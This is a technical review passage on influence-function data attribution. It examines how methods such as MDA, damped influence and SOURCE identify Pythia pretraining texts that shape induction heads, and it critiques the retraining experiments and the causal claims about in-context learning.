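The same score is also minus the inner product of the two natural gradients, with $F$ defining lengths and angles:

$$\mathcal I(z)=-\bigl(F^{-1}\nabla f\bigr)^{\top}F\,\bigl(F^{-1}\nabla L(z)\bigr).$$

A sample scores highly if the step that lowers its loss also raises the probe. Chen and colleagues reach this result by replacing the Hessian with $F$, which they justify for models near an optimum. But they need the model to be near an optimum only to connect the result to the classical formula. If we define the score with $F$ from the start, the interpretation holds at any stage of training, provided that $F$ is invertible or damped.

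The score describes only the effect of one small step on one sample, and later steps could strengthen or erase that effect. Pythia's developers trained with the Adam optimiser rather than natural gradients. Adam rescales each parameter's gradient separately according to its recent size. Replacing $F^{-1}$ with Adam's scaling at the checkpoint would describe an actual training step more closely.

### A damped objective around the current weights

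*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) offers another interpretation, which Grosse and colleagues adopted for large language models. It replaces the training loss with an objective that the current weights $\theta_0$ minimise by construction. In the notation of *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), adapted to a single sample, the objective is

$$Q(\theta;\epsilon)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}D_i(\theta,\theta_0)+\epsilon\,L(z,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2.$$

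The term $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the model's output on training sample $i$ has moved from its current value. For a convex function $\phi$, it is the gap between $\phi$ and its tangent line:

$$D_\phi(u,v)=\phi(u)-\phi(v)-\nabla\phi(v)^{\top}(u-v).$$

With the usual language-model loss, this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It doesn't depend on the correct next token. The last term penalises changes to the weights. Both penalties are zero at $\theta_0$ and never negative, so $\theta_0$ is a minimum when $\epsilon=0$, even for a network with random weights.

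For small changes $\Delta=\theta-\theta_0$, the average divergence is about $\tfrac12\Delta^{\top}G\Delta$, where $G$ is the Gauss–Newton matrix. Setting the gradient of the objective to zero then gives

$$(G+\lambda I)\,\Delta=-\epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\theta_0),$$

and multiplying the solution by the gradient of the probe gives the damped influence score. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) derives the response for any quantity measured on the model, so the argument covers a head's probe as well as a test loss.

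This interpretation fits the actual calculation better than the classical one does, because EK-FAC approximates $G$ and damping supplies $\lambda$. It also makes the damping factor part of the score's definition, so two researchers who use different values of $\lambda$ measure different things.

The drawback is that the objective penalises every change in the model's predictions, including improvements. At step 500 the predictions are poor, and further training will change most of them. If a repetitive text pushes a head towards copying, and copying would improve predictions across the corpus, the objective penalises those improvements. *Steering by Influence* describes the same property as an advantage when the target is one concept, because it favours specific effects over directions that disturb the whole model. But the formation of an induction head probably changes predictions on many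 texts, so the objective could reduce the weight of the direction that matters.

*Groups Don't Move as One* checks its influence estimates against the full response to this objective rather than against retraining. The same check would take little compute for a head in Pythia-14M. One could minimise the objective for a few hundred samples and compare the resulting changes in the probe with the scores. Good agreement would support EK-FAC and the linear approximation, but not the assumption that the objective resembles training.

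### When the order of samples matters

Both interpretations describe a sample's effect at one set of weights. A two-step example shows how much this can leave out.

Suppose a head has two weights, $a$ for attending to the right token and $c$ for copying what it reads. The probe is $f=ac$, since neither ability is useful without the other. A repetitive text has the loss $-ac$, up to a constant. Another text has the loss $-c$, so it trains only copying. Both weights start at 0, and the learning rate is 1.

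If the copying text comes first, it raises $c$ to 1. The repetitive text then has the gradient $(-c,-a)=(-1,0)$ and raises $a$ to 1. The probe ends at 1, and deleting either text would leave it at 0. In the opposite order, the repetitive text has a zero gradient and changes nothing. The copying text then raises $c$, but $a$ is still 0, so the probe ends at 0 with or without the repetitive text.

For the run that starts with the copying text, the table compares each text's effect with its score at different checkpoints. The scores leave out curvature, so each one is the negative of the dot product of the two gradients.

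| | Copying text | Repetitive text |
|---|---|---|
| Score before training | 0 | 0 |
| Score after the first step | 0 | 1 |
| Score after both steps | 1 | 2 |
| True contribution (fall in the probe if deleted) | 1 | 1 |

The copying text's score after the first step is zero, even though the head would not have formed without that text. Real heads start with small random weights rather than exact zeros, so their scores would be small instead of zero. Each Pythia step also averages over 1,024 samples, so both kinds of text probably appear in most steps. If so, the exact order of two texts matters much less than the head's stage of development.

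### Following a sample through training

Unrolling methods deal with order by tracing a small change in a sample's weight through every later training step. Suppose a sample $z$ appears once, at step $k$, in a batch of $B$ samples. With plain gradient descent, giving it slightly more weight first shifts the parameters at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta_{k+1}}{d\epsilon}=-\frac{\eta_k}{B}\,\nabla L(z,\theta_k).$$

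Each later step changes this shift according to the curvature $H_s$ of that step's loss:

$$\frac{d\theta_{s+1}}{d\epsilon}=(I-\eta_sH_s)\,\frac{d\theta_s}{d\epsilon}.$$

Multiplying the shift at the final step $T$ by $\nabla f(\theta_T)$ gives the influence on the probe. The calculation requires neither a minimum nor an inverse. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), an earlier version of the work on SOURCE described below, points out that unrolling can therefore account for the learning-rate schedule and a sample's position in training.

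Negative curvature isn't a problem either. If $\eta_sH_s$ is 0.01 along some direction for 500 steps, the shift shrinks to $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%, of its original size. If it is −0.01, the shift grows about 145-fold. A sample used just before a head begins to form could therefore have a large effect. The classical formula would give that direction the wrong sign.

In the two-step example, unrolling gives the copying text an influence of 2 and the repetitive text an influence of 1. Unrolling includes the copying text's effect on $a$, which comes only through the later step. The value of 2 is too high because unrolling is still a first-order estimate, and the probe in this run grows with the square of the copying text's weight.

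### SOURCE and what it would take to apply it to a head

Exact unrolling takes a lot of compute because it works through every training step. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proposes an approximation called SOURCE. According to *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025), SOURCE divides training into a few segments and treats the gradients and Gauss–Newton curvature within each as stationary and independent.

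These assumptions turn a long product of matrices into a short formula. Along a direction with curvature $h$, in a segment of $K$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, the contributions of a sample that could appear at any step form a geometric series. Apart from a constant, their sum multiplies the sample's gradient by

$$\eta\sum_{j=0}^{K-1}(1-\eta h)^j\approx\frac{1-e^{-K\eta h}}{h}.$$

If the direction is steep or the segment long, this is close to $1/h$, the factor in the classical formula. If the direction is nearly flat, it is close to $K\eta$, because training has not had time to move far. Damping has almost the same effect when $\lambda=1/(K\eta)$. With $K\eta=1$, the factors are:

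| Curvature | Classical, no damping | SOURCE, one segment | Damped, $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

For positive curvature, the SOURCE factor is never more than about 30% above the damped one. A damped score can therefore approximate a sample's effect over a stretch of training if the gradients and curvature barely change during it. That condition is doubtful while the head is forming.

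To apply SOURCE to a head, a researcher would save several checkpoints across the window and divide them into segments, ideally with a boundary where the head's score begins to rise. Chen and colleagues already saved their models frequently during these windows. The researcher would estimate the curvature in each segment, compute the probe's gradient only at the end, and carry it back through the segments, multiplying it by $e^{-K\eta G}$ for each one.

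The public data order shows when the model used each training sample, so the calculation needs gradients only from the checkpoints in that sample's segment. With two checkpoints per segment, scoring would take about twice as long as with a single checkpoint, plus the time for the extra curvature estimates. The formula would also need adjusting for Adam. If the calculation covered only the head's own weights, it would still omit effects that arrive through other heads.

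Like MAGIC, SOURCE may be less accurate in the first steps of pretraining, when a small change can have irregular effects on the rest of the run.

### Influence that changes sign

In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) measured how influence changes during training. They sampled many sets of weights near each checkpoint and recorded how the losses on two examples varied together across those weights. If the losses tend to fall together, training on one example helps the model on the other.

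They expected the largest changes when a model moves from one kind of solution to another. Let $U$ and $V$ be the two solutions, with probabilities $\pi_U$ and $\pi_V$, and let $\mu_{i,U}$ be the average loss on sample $i$ under $U$. The switch adds the following term to the covariance between the losses on samples $i$ and $j$:

$$\pi_U\pi_V(\mu_{i,U}-\mu_{i,V})(\mu_{j,U}-\mu_{j,V}).$$

The product $\pi_U\pi_V$ is 0.25 when both solutions are equally likely, but only 0.09 when one has a probability of 90%. Influence should therefore peak in the middle of a transition, most strongly for samples on which the two solutions differ. It can also change sign if the term containing this product outweighs the usual influence.

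Lee and colleagues tested this on a small linear network that learned the features of eight plants and animals. The network first learned to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then individual species. Training on "dog" helped the network learn "sparrow" while it was learning what animals have in common, but hindered it once it had to separate mammals from birds. Influence peaked as the network learned each new distinction.

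Retraining without a sample produced a similar pattern, and so did a formula derived for the network. The agreement with retraining somewhat overstates the accuracy of the sampled estimates, because Lee and colleagues displayed the sampling settings that matched retraining best. But damped classical influence, the type of score used in MDA, also showed the pattern. When Lee and colleagues removed a sample only for short periods, the loss changed most if the removal fell in the stage where the sample's estimated influence peaked.

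The language-model experiments used Pythia and grouped tokens by their role in the text. The influence between tokens that continue a repeated pattern began to change around step 128, strengthened for roughly 30,000 steps and then declined. Opening and closing delimiters, such as brackets, helped each other very early in training, but this soon reversed as the model learned to tell them apart.

Most of these measurements concern influence on a loss, so they don't show how a head's probe would behave. Lee and colleagues came closer to showing this in a small language model they trained from scratch. Giving repeated patterns more weight sped up the formation of induction heads significantly more when they did it just as the induction circuit began to form than when they did it earlier.

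Sign changes also make unrolling harder, because early help and later harm can cancel out if a method adds up a sample's effects over many checkpoints. Lee and colleagues suggest this could happen but don't demonstrate it. Cancellation should matter less for a sample that appears only once in training, as long as the method counts it at the right step.

### Can one checkpoint represent the whole window?

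A score from one checkpoint is best read as a local ranking, an estimate of which samples would strengthen the head if the model took a small step on them from those weights. This applies even to samples the model hasn't reached yet. Lee and colleagues point out that influence is still well defined for them, as the effect of introducing a sample rather than giving it more weight.

Applying the ranking to the whole window also assumes that the same samples help throughout. This is plausible for induction heads, since repetitive text could reward copying at every stage. Chen and colleagues also found that samples from different parts of the window all helped the head when used in the middle of it. They rely on the same assumption when they insert samples from steps 1,000–1,999 into Pythia-14M's training at step 900, before the scored window begins. The successful retraining supports using the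 scores to choose large groups of samples, but it doesn't show that the ranking of individual samples stays the same or that the scores identify when a sample mattered.

A direct test would be to score the same samples at steps 1,000, 1,250, 1,500, 1,750 and 1,999 of Pythia-14M and compare the rankings. This would take about 58 GPU-hours, at 11.6 per checkpoint. If the rankings agreed, one checkpoint would be enough for most purposes. If they disagreed, covering the window would require either separate scores for each stage or a method that follows samples through training.

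## Does removing or repeating high-scoring samples change the head?

Chen and colleagues retrained four small Pythia models with the highest-scoring samples either masked or repeated. Masking these samples weakened the chosen head or delayed its formation, and repeating them made it form sooner. Doing the same to random samples had little effect. This is the main evidence that head-level scores identify data that matters to a head, although the experiments tested large groups of samples rather than single texts.

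### What the retraining changed

The retraining runs kept the original Pythia settings, random seed and data order, so treated and untreated runs differed only in how they used the chosen samples.

Chen and colleagues deleted a sample by masking its gradient, so the sample no longer contributed to the update. With about 10% of samples masked, each batch of 1,024 loses around 100 on average. They repeated samples by inserting a copy of each at a set step. At the usual batch size, 100,000 copies fill about 98 batches, so the model trains only on high-scoring text for about 98 steps.

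| Model and head | Steps scanned | Samples scored | Copies inserted | Insertion step | Samples masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M, induction | 1,000–1,999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 | 900 | 100,000 |
| 31M, induction | 0–1,199 | 1,228,800 | 120,000 | 800 | 120,000 |
| 70M, induction | 0–999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 | 700 | 100,000 |
| 160M, induction | 0–799 | 819,200 | 100,000 | 600 | 80,000 |
| 14M, previous-token | 0–1,199 | 1,228,800 | 100,000 | 500 | 100,000 |
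| 31M, previous-token | 0–1,099 | 1,126,400 | 110,000 | 800 | 110,000 |
| 70M, previous-token | 0–899 | 921,600 | 80,000 | 600 | 80,000 |
| 160M, previous-token | 0–699 | 716,800 | 70,000 | 500 | 10,000 |

The paper describes the selection as at most 10% of the samples, which is roughly right for most rows. The two exceptions are in Pythia-160M, where the copies for the induction head amount to 12% of the scored samples and the masking for the previous-token head covers only 1.4%. The paper doesn't explain either number.

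Neither treatment is the tiny change in weight that the influence formula describes. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, report that influence functions are often imprecise and tend to underestimate the effect of removing sets of samples. A quadratic loss with one parameter shows why. If the removed group supplies a share $q$ of the total curvature, then

$$\text{true shift}=\frac{\text{predicted shift}}{1-q}.$$

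Removing a random tenth of the data removes about a tenth of the curvature, so the true shift in a parameter is about 11% larger than the influence function predicts. If the removed tenth instead consists of the texts that constrain the parameter most, and they supply 80% of its curvature, the true shift is five times the prediction. High-scoring samples could well be such texts for the weights behind copying. The scores may still rank samples correctly despite this error, but they can't predict how long removing those samples will delay a head's formation.

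### Seeing the samples sooner, or seeing them twice

In Pythia-14M, the copies for the induction head enter training at step 900, before the scanned window begins at step 1,000. The model therefore trains on every selected sample twice, the first time between 100 and 1,100 steps earlier than it otherwise would. In the other three models, these copies enter during the window. If the selected samples are spread evenly, about two thirds of the copies in Pythia-31M and about three quarters in Pythia-160M repeat text that the model has already trained on.

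Inserting random samples at the same step controls for the extra training, but it doesn't show whether the high-scoring samples helped because the model saw them earlier or because it saw them twice. A researcher could separate the two by inserting the copies at step 900 and masking the originals when they appear later, so that the model would see each text only once, but earlier.

Chen and colleagues also spread the copies over steps 900 to 1,400 instead of inserting them all at once. The copies arrived about 250 steps later on average, yet the natural samples helped the head more than they did with the single burst. If arriving early were all that mattered, the single burst should have helped more. However, the researchers attribute the difference to the disruption caused by a burst of similar gradients, and a large enough disruption could hide a benefit from early arrival.

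A smaller experiment avoids the problem by replacing the high-scoring samples in steps 1,400–1,500 of Pythia-14M's training, either with high-scoring samples from other stages or with random ones. The induction score was more than three standard errors lower with the random replacements. Every run had the same number of samples at the same steps, so the difference must come from the texts.

### How large are the effects?

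Chen and colleagues present the main results as training curves and describe them in words. Deletion consistently suppressed or delayed both kinds of head, and insertion made the rise happen earlier. They give exact scores only for a related experiment, which inserted synthetic text imitating the patterns in Pythia-14M's top samples. The scores below come from the end of each training interval.

| Model | Synthetic samples inserted | Induction score without them | Induction score with them | Difference |
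|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 100,000 | 0.432 | 0.485 | +0.053 |
| Pythia-31M | 20,000 | 0.472 | 0.523 | +0.051 |
| Pythia-70M | 20,000 | 0.304 | 0.352 | +0.048 |
| Pythia-160M | 10,000 | 0.508 | 0.558 | +0.050 |

The gain is close to 0.05 in every model, even though Pythia-160M received a tenth as many samples as Pythia-14M. The heads without the added text had risen by 0.2 to 0.4 from the early noise level of about 0.1, so the insertions added a modest amount to that rise, between an eighth and a quarter. Part of this effect could come from training on extra data of any kind, because the table compares the treated models with models that received no insertion.

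A larger set of 25 runs on Pythia-14M tested three kinds of inserted text (natural high-scoring, synthetic and random) in four amounts from 12,500 to 100,000 samples and on two schedules, plus one untreated run. The head grew stronger as the amount of high-scoring or synthetic text increased, as one would expect if the text itself causes the effect. The synthetic text worked better than the natural samples up to 50,000 samples, but worse at 100,000. Chen and colleagues suggest that the synthetic text had run out of variety by then, since it came from only about 900 patterns.

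In Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, inserting natural samples lowered the induction score before the head strengthened. Chen and colleagues interpret this drop as a sign of faster emergence rather than a failure of the method. The drop could equally come from the disruption they describe for bursts of similar text. Spreading out the inserted copies in these two models would help decide between these explanations, because a drop caused by disruption should then shrink.

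### Would a simpler selection work as well?

The top-ranked samples are stable across random seeds, so their selection is unlikely to be an accident of sampling. But the retrained models all use Pythia's own seed, so the retraining has not been tested with other initial weights. Those could lead a different head to do the copying, and could also change the size of the effect.

Chen and colleagues also ran a more demanding control to test whether MDA merely finds texts with repeated phrases, because earlier research had linked repeated pairs of tokens to the formation of induction heads. They built a comparison set with the same two- and three-token sequences as the selected samples, and also controlled for entropy (how unpredictable the text is) and subject area. Inserting the samples that MDA selected still strengthened the head most.

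The result counts against the simplest explanation, but the selected texts could still differ in other easily measured ways, such as the length of the repeated passages or the distance between them. A stricter baseline would measure how often an induction head's rule gives the right answer on a text:

$$c(z)=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\mathbf 1\bigl[x_{t+1}=y_t\bigr].$$

Here $T$ is the length of the text and $y_t$ is the copy target, the token that followed the previous occurrence of $x_t$. Positions where $x_t$ has not appeared before count as zero. For "lamp seven river lamp seven river", the copy target matches the next token at two of the five positions, so $c=0.4$. Computing $c$ for a million samples requires no neural network. If the texts with the highest $c$ changed the head as much as the texts that MDA selects, researchers wouldn't need influence functions to find data for induction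 heads. MDA would then be useful mainly for heads whose function has no such simple formula.

The remaining control used a second outcome measure because the prefix-matching score covers only attention. The retrained versions of Pythia-14M ranked in the same order on the earlier test of how far the correct token's logit falls without the head. The selected data therefore affected what the head contributes to predictions on repeated random tokens, as well as where it attends.

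### Are the samples necessary or sufficient?

Chen and colleagues present deletion and repetition together as a test of necessity and sufficiency, and write that deletion confirms the samples are "necessary" for the head to develop. Their results don't support either word in its ordinary sense, because treated and untreated models eventually reached similar scores in most cases. When a head still formed after deletion, the deleted samples were necessary only for it to form on time.

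This outcome isn't surprising, because Chen and colleagues estimate that the top tenth of the samples holds only about half of the total positive influence. The other half stays in the training data, and the masking applies only within the window. If a head forms once enough helpful influence has built up, removing half of that influence would double the time this takes without changing the end point. Chen and colleagues favour this kind of explanation, which they call "steady accumulation", and conclude that the broad training distribution, rather than a small set of texts, produces the heads.

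They also masked a random 95% of the samples in a window, and the induction score still rose noticeably. If a head keeps developing on a random twentieth of the data, no particular text can be very important. But this result fits less well with accumulation, because if formation depended on the number of tokens the model had learned from, removing 95% of them should have slowed it about twentyfold.

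The proportion of repetitive text may matter more than the amount. A random twentieth of the samples has about the same mixture as the full set, whereas deleting the top tenth changes the mixture. The optimiser could add to this effect, because Adam's rescaling soon restores the updates to nearly their usual size even if masking makes the gradients much smaller. To separate proportion from amount, one run could mask a random 95% of all samples and another could mask 95% of the high-scoring samples and nothing else, so that both models learn from the same number of high-scoring texts. The head should form much more slowly in the second run if the proportion matters, and at a similar pace in both if the amount does.

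The insertion experiments can't show that the samples are enough to build the head either, since it also forms without the added copies. Showing that would require training a model on the samples alone, or adding them to a corpus in which no induction head would otherwise form. The first experiment would take little compute with Pythia-14M. One copy could train from random weights on only the 100,000 selected texts, and another on 100,000 texts chosen at random.

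### When other heads change as well

The experiments track one head of each kind per model, but the treatments affect all of them. In Pythia-14M, secondary induction heads responded to different degrees but remained induction heads.

In Pythia-160M, some heads weakened while others grew stronger. One head's induction score fell by 0.26, and it stopped behaving like an induction head. Chen and colleagues suggest that it may have "handed off" its role to other heads, but they present this as preliminary and leave the explanation open.

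Such compensation makes single-head results harder to interpret. Suppose one head's score falls by 0.26 while two others rise by 0.13 each. A researcher who tracked only the weakened head would conclude that the data change had damaged the mechanism, even though the model might copy repeated text as well as before. Researchers therefore also need a measure of the whole model, such as its loss on the second half of a repeated random sequence, where only the first half helps predict the tokens.

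The choice of head can also bias the comparison. Chen and colleagues focus on the strongest induction head, which they identified in ordinary training. If a treatment only changed which heads do the copying, that head's score would tend to fall because it started as the highest. This can't explain the main results, since random treatments barely affected the chosen heads and insertion strengthened them, but it does matter for the fall of 0.26. Comparing every head's score after several random deletions would show how much the heads doing the copying change in Pythia-160M regardless of which samples are deleted.

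### Do induction heads cause in-context learning?

Chen and colleagues also use the retrained models to argue that induction heads cause in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They measure it as the drop in loss from the beginning of a passage to its 500th token:

$$C=\overline{L}_{0:50}-L_{500}.$$

The score is the average loss over the first 50 tokens minus the loss at token 500. If these are 6.0 and 5.2, the score is 0.8. The paper prints the subtraction in the reverse order, but it treats a positive score as evidence that the model uses its context, which fits the order given here. The test texts come from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

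Under the same deletions and insertions, the in-context learning score changed along with the induction score. When the head formed late, the in-context learning score also rose late, and when the head strengthened, that score improved. Chen and colleagues call this direct causal evidence for the link that Olsson and colleagues proposed.

The experiments show that the data affects both measures, but not that the effect on in-context learning comes through the head. The selected samples contain a lot of long-range repetition, so training on them strengthens any part of the network that uses earlier text. Masking them removes their gradients from all the weights, so other heads and the multilayer perceptrons also lose that training signal. In-context learning could then get worse even if the change in the induction head had no effect on it.

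The objection can be made exact. Let $\Delta h$ be the change in the head's strength and $\Delta C$ the change in the in-context learning score:

$$\Delta C=\beta\,\Delta h+\gamma.$$

Here $\beta$ is the head's own contribution, and $\gamma$ is the effect of the data change through every other part of the model. If masking lowers the head's score by 0.1 and the in-context learning score by 0.2, then $\beta=2$ if $\gamma=0$. But the same observations also fit $\beta=0$ and $\gamma=-0.2$. Economists who use an outside change to estimate a causal effect call the assumption $\gamma=0$ the exclusion restriction. It's hard to defend here because the data change acts on the whole network.

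The score can also be misleading because it rises both when late tokens become easier to predict and when early tokens become harder. If inserting large amounts of markup and code raised the early loss on Wikipedia text from 6.0 to 6.2 and left the late loss at 5.2, the score would go from 0.8 to 1.0 without any better use of context. Plotting the two losses separately would show whether this had happened.

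Chen and colleagues concede that they "cannot entirely preclude the presence of latent confounders", but reasonably argue that their experiments offer more control than observing ordinary training. The lay summary on the paper's conference page makes a much stronger claim, that the circuits are "directly responsible" for a model's ability to learn new tasks from examples. The in-context learning score doesn't test this ability, because it measures only the loss on encyclopedia articles and involves no tasks or worked examples.

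Two experiments could isolate the induction heads' contribution. One is to switch off these heads in the treated and untreated models at the same training step. If the gap between the models' in-context learning scores disappears, the heads probably mediated the effect. The other is to mask the selected samples' gradients only in the induction heads' parameter blocks, so the rest of the network still learns from those samples. If the in-context learning score then fell, it would be much harder to attribute the drop to missed training in other parts of the network.

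The causal link may well exist, since Olsson and colleagues had already found causal evidence for it in small models. The retraining experiments add a new kind of evidence, but it fits both the hypothesis and the rival explanation.

### When selected samples do no better than random ones

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper whose team includes all three developers of MDA, reports a less encouraging result. It used influence functions to find the fine-tuning examples that make a language model abstain, meaning that it declines to answer a question with no reliable answer. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight did not reliably work better than doing the same to random examples, and sometimes moved the behaviour in the wrong direction.

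They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on 64,000 pairs of instructions and responses, and changed 1,600 of the pairs. The quantity $f$ was the average log-probability of abstaining answers to 300 separate questions. As in MDA, each retrained model saw its data in a fixed order. They also tried other weights and changed between 800 and 3,200 examples, but found no consistent relation between the size of the change and its effect.

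Rewriting the responses worked much better. Luo and colleagues kept each selected instruction but replaced its response with either an abstention or an agreement to answer. After ordinary fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter model abstained on 47% of unanswerable questions. That share rose to 50% when they rewrote random examples as abstentions, 60% when they rewrote the highest-scoring examples, and 63% when they rewrote the lowest-scoring ones. The lowest-scoring examples were promising targets because their original responses discouraged abstention the most.

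A second test on the same model looked at refusals of harmful requests. The table gives the results on HarmBench, a set of such requests. Higher numbers mean safer behaviour.

| Treatment | Expected change | Influence-selected examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.841 | 0.841 |
| Double the weight of the highest-scoring | Rise | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Delete the lowest-scoring | Rise | 0.825 | 0.806 |
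| Delete the highest-scoring | Fall | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Rewrite the highest-scoring as refusals | Rise | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite the highest-scoring as compliance | Fall | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Deleting the examples predicted to help refusal gave the same score as deleting those predicted to hinder it, so the sign of the influence score did not predict the effect of deletion on this benchmark. Luo and colleagues cite similar findings in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Zhe Li and colleagues, 2025) and the post *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (Dohun Lee, J Rosser and colleagues, 2026).

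These results don't contradict the Pythia experiments, because the settings differ in almost every respect:

| | Pythia experiments | Fine-tuning experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of training | Start of pretraining | Fine-tuning of pretrained models |
| Target | One attention head | Abstention or refusal by the whole model |
| Weights used for the score | The head's own | Multilayer perceptrons |
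| Samples changed | Usually 70,000–120,000 | 1,600 |
| Share of the data | Usually about 10% | 2.5% |
| Outcome measure | Attention on repeated random tokens | Answers that another model classifies |

The share of the data changed probably doesn't fully explain the difference, since Luo and colleagues still found no reliable advantage when they changed 5% of the examples, half of the usual share in the Pythia experiments. The target seems to matter more. An induction head applies one rule, which the same kind of text repeatedly reinforces, and early in pretraining the head has not yet formed. A pretrained model can already abstain, and it does so for many different reasons, so the influence of a fine-tuning example on that behaviour may be too small or too variable to detect by deleting examples.

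The outcome measures also differ in sensitivity. A head's attention on synthetic sequences is a continuous number that researchers can average over as many sequences as they need, so even small shifts are detectable. Abstention changes only when a whole answer changes. Reweighting in the fine-tuning experiments may have altered some internal parts of the models without changing enough answers to affect the results. MDA's success therefore gives little reason to expect reweighting data to steer a complex behaviour, even if several heads behind that behaviour responded to it.

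Rewriting the high-scoring samples would also be a useful test for heads. Pretraining text has no separate response to replace, but a researcher could swap tokens in each repeated passage so that it no longer matches its earlier copy. The texts would keep their length, format and most of their vocabulary. If the induction head then formed as late as it does after deletion, the repetition itself would explain the samples' effect. If it formed at the usual time, something else about those texts must have contributed to its formation.

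## Which data scores highest, and is it specific to one head?

The highest-scoring samples for induction heads are texts that repeat an unusual string, often character for character. Many are barely readable. Chen and colleagues found settings files, database exports and runs of meaningless letters near the top of the ranking for Pythia-14M. The same samples tend to score highly for the model's other induction heads, so the ranking seems to reflect a function that several heads share.

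### What the top samples look like

These examples come from the top 0.1% of samples for the induction head of Pythia-14M.

| Text | What recurs |
|---|---|
| XML file with the colours of a computer terminal | Encoded strings that begin with `YnBsaX` and share more than a hundred characters |
| PHP code | Short names such as `subject` and `bool`, in a comment and again in the function below it |
| Assembly code | Long function names that look like random letters |
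| LaTeX question and answer about topology | The command `\mathbf{Top}` and the word "coequaliser" |
| Database of university courses | Coordinates, the university's name and a web link several hundred characters long |
| Meaningless characters | `AczgAczgAczg` |

Most of these strings are hard to predict except by copying. A model can often guess the next word of a repeated English phrase from grammar or common usage, but not the next character of an encoded colour. The function names in the assembly code are an extreme case, because they are names from the Android operating system with every letter moved 13 places along the alphabet ("android" appears as "naqebvq"). Without copying, the model's loss stays high at every repetition. A head that copies slightly better lowers the loss a lot, so the influence formula gives such texts high scores.

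The samples train more than one skill. The XML file and the database repeat long passages, while the PHP code mostly repeats short pairs, such as a dollar sign followed by "subject". The meaningless sample contains a long run of the letter A. When one token repeats without a break, the next token is the same as the current one, so a head can copy the right token by attending to its own position. Such text could teach a head to copy without teaching it to search earlier text.

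Chen and colleagues describe the highest-scoring data as mainly LaTeX and XML. But Pythia's training corpus contains a lot of scientific writing and code, so any large selection would include some. Showing that these formats are overrepresented would require comparing each one's share of the top samples with its share of the corpus.

### Looser repetition in larger models

Chen and colleagues list five top samples each for OLMo-2-1B and OLMo-2-7B. Exact repeats are less common in these lists. One sample for the 1B model is an alphabetical run of words, "embassy embattled embedded embedding", which repeats the opening letters but never a whole word. Another lists the episodes of a television series by number. The samples for the 7B model include a table of months and values, and a list of near-identical search phrases that misspell "magnesium hydroxide" differently each time.

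Chen and colleagues suggest that induction heads in larger models respond to repeated structure more than to repeated tokens. This would fit Olsson and colleagues' finding that heads that copy literally also handle looser matches. However, ten examples is a small sample, the OLMo-2 models were trained on different data, and nobody retrained the models to test whether these examples affect the heads.

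The stage of training could also explain the difference. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, point out that the public OLMo checkpoints start after about 4 billion tokens, probably too late to show induction heads forming. If Chen and colleagues scored the OLMo-2 heads after they already worked, the models would have predicted exact repeats well, and those texts would have had small gradients. Looser repetition, which the heads did not yet handle well, would then score highest. Scoring Pythia-14M again at a late checkpoint would test this without a larger model. If its top samples also became more abstract, model size would not be the reason.

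### How concentrated is the influence?

In all four Pythia models, the scores have a heavy tail, meaning that a few samples score far above the rest. Chen and colleagues report a power law with an exponent close to 3. The top 10% of samples account for up to half of the total positive score.

Some concentration would appear even if the scores meant nothing. If they were pure noise from a bell curve, the top tenth of the positive scores would hold about 26% of the positive total. For a power law in which the frequency of a score $x$ falls as $x^{-\alpha}$, the top fraction $q$ holds a share of

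$$q^{(\alpha-2)/(\alpha-1)}.$$

At $\alpha=3$ this share is $\sqrt q$, or 32% for the top tenth. The reported share is higher, which suggests that the power law describes only the upper part of the distribution. The top tenth's share would be 50% if, for example, about 60% of the positive scores were close to zero and the rest followed the power law.

So the influence is more concentrated than noise would be, but this doesn't prove that the head depends on only a few samples. Even in the smallest model, the top tenth contains tens of thousands of texts, and half of the positive total comes from texts outside it. The heavy tail may also have little to do with copying. A score is the dot product of a sample's gradient with the vector $u$, so if a few texts have very large gradients, the scores will have a heavy tail for almost any $u$. Scoring the same samples against random directions would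 show how much of the tail is specific to the induction probe.

A high score also doesn't make a text irreplaceable. If training skips the highest-scoring texts, the model copies less well for a while, so its loss on the remaining repetitive texts stays high and their gradients stay large. Training on those texts can then improve copying as the missing ones would have. A score calculated at a single checkpoint doesn't capture this substitution.

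Many samples have negative scores, which means that training on them should weaken the head. Chen and colleagues found that the positive scores add up to substantially more than the negative ones. They call this a "net positive drive" and offer it as an explanation for why the head forms. Adding up the formula over all $N$ samples shows what the surplus measures:

$$\sum_{z}\mathcal I_{\text{MDA}}(z)=-\sum_z\nabla_{\theta_h}L(z)^{\top}u=-N\,\nabla_{\theta_h}R^{\top}u.$$

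The sum of the scores is positive when moving the head's weights along $u$, the direction of better copying, lowers the average training loss. That should be roughly true of any head whose weights are learning to copy, so a positive sum mostly just reflects that the head is improving. At a minimum of the training loss, $\nabla R$ is zero and the positive and negative scores cancel exactly, so a positive sum is also direct evidence that the model is not at the minimum the classical derivation assumes.

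### A steady supply of data and a sudden change

Chen and colleagues divided the training window into intervals of 100 steps and found similar numbers of high-scoring samples in each, with similar scores. Shuffled data would produce this pattern anyway, but it does rule out an unusual batch of text as the trigger for the sharp rise in Pythia-14M's induction score between steps 1,200 and 2,000.

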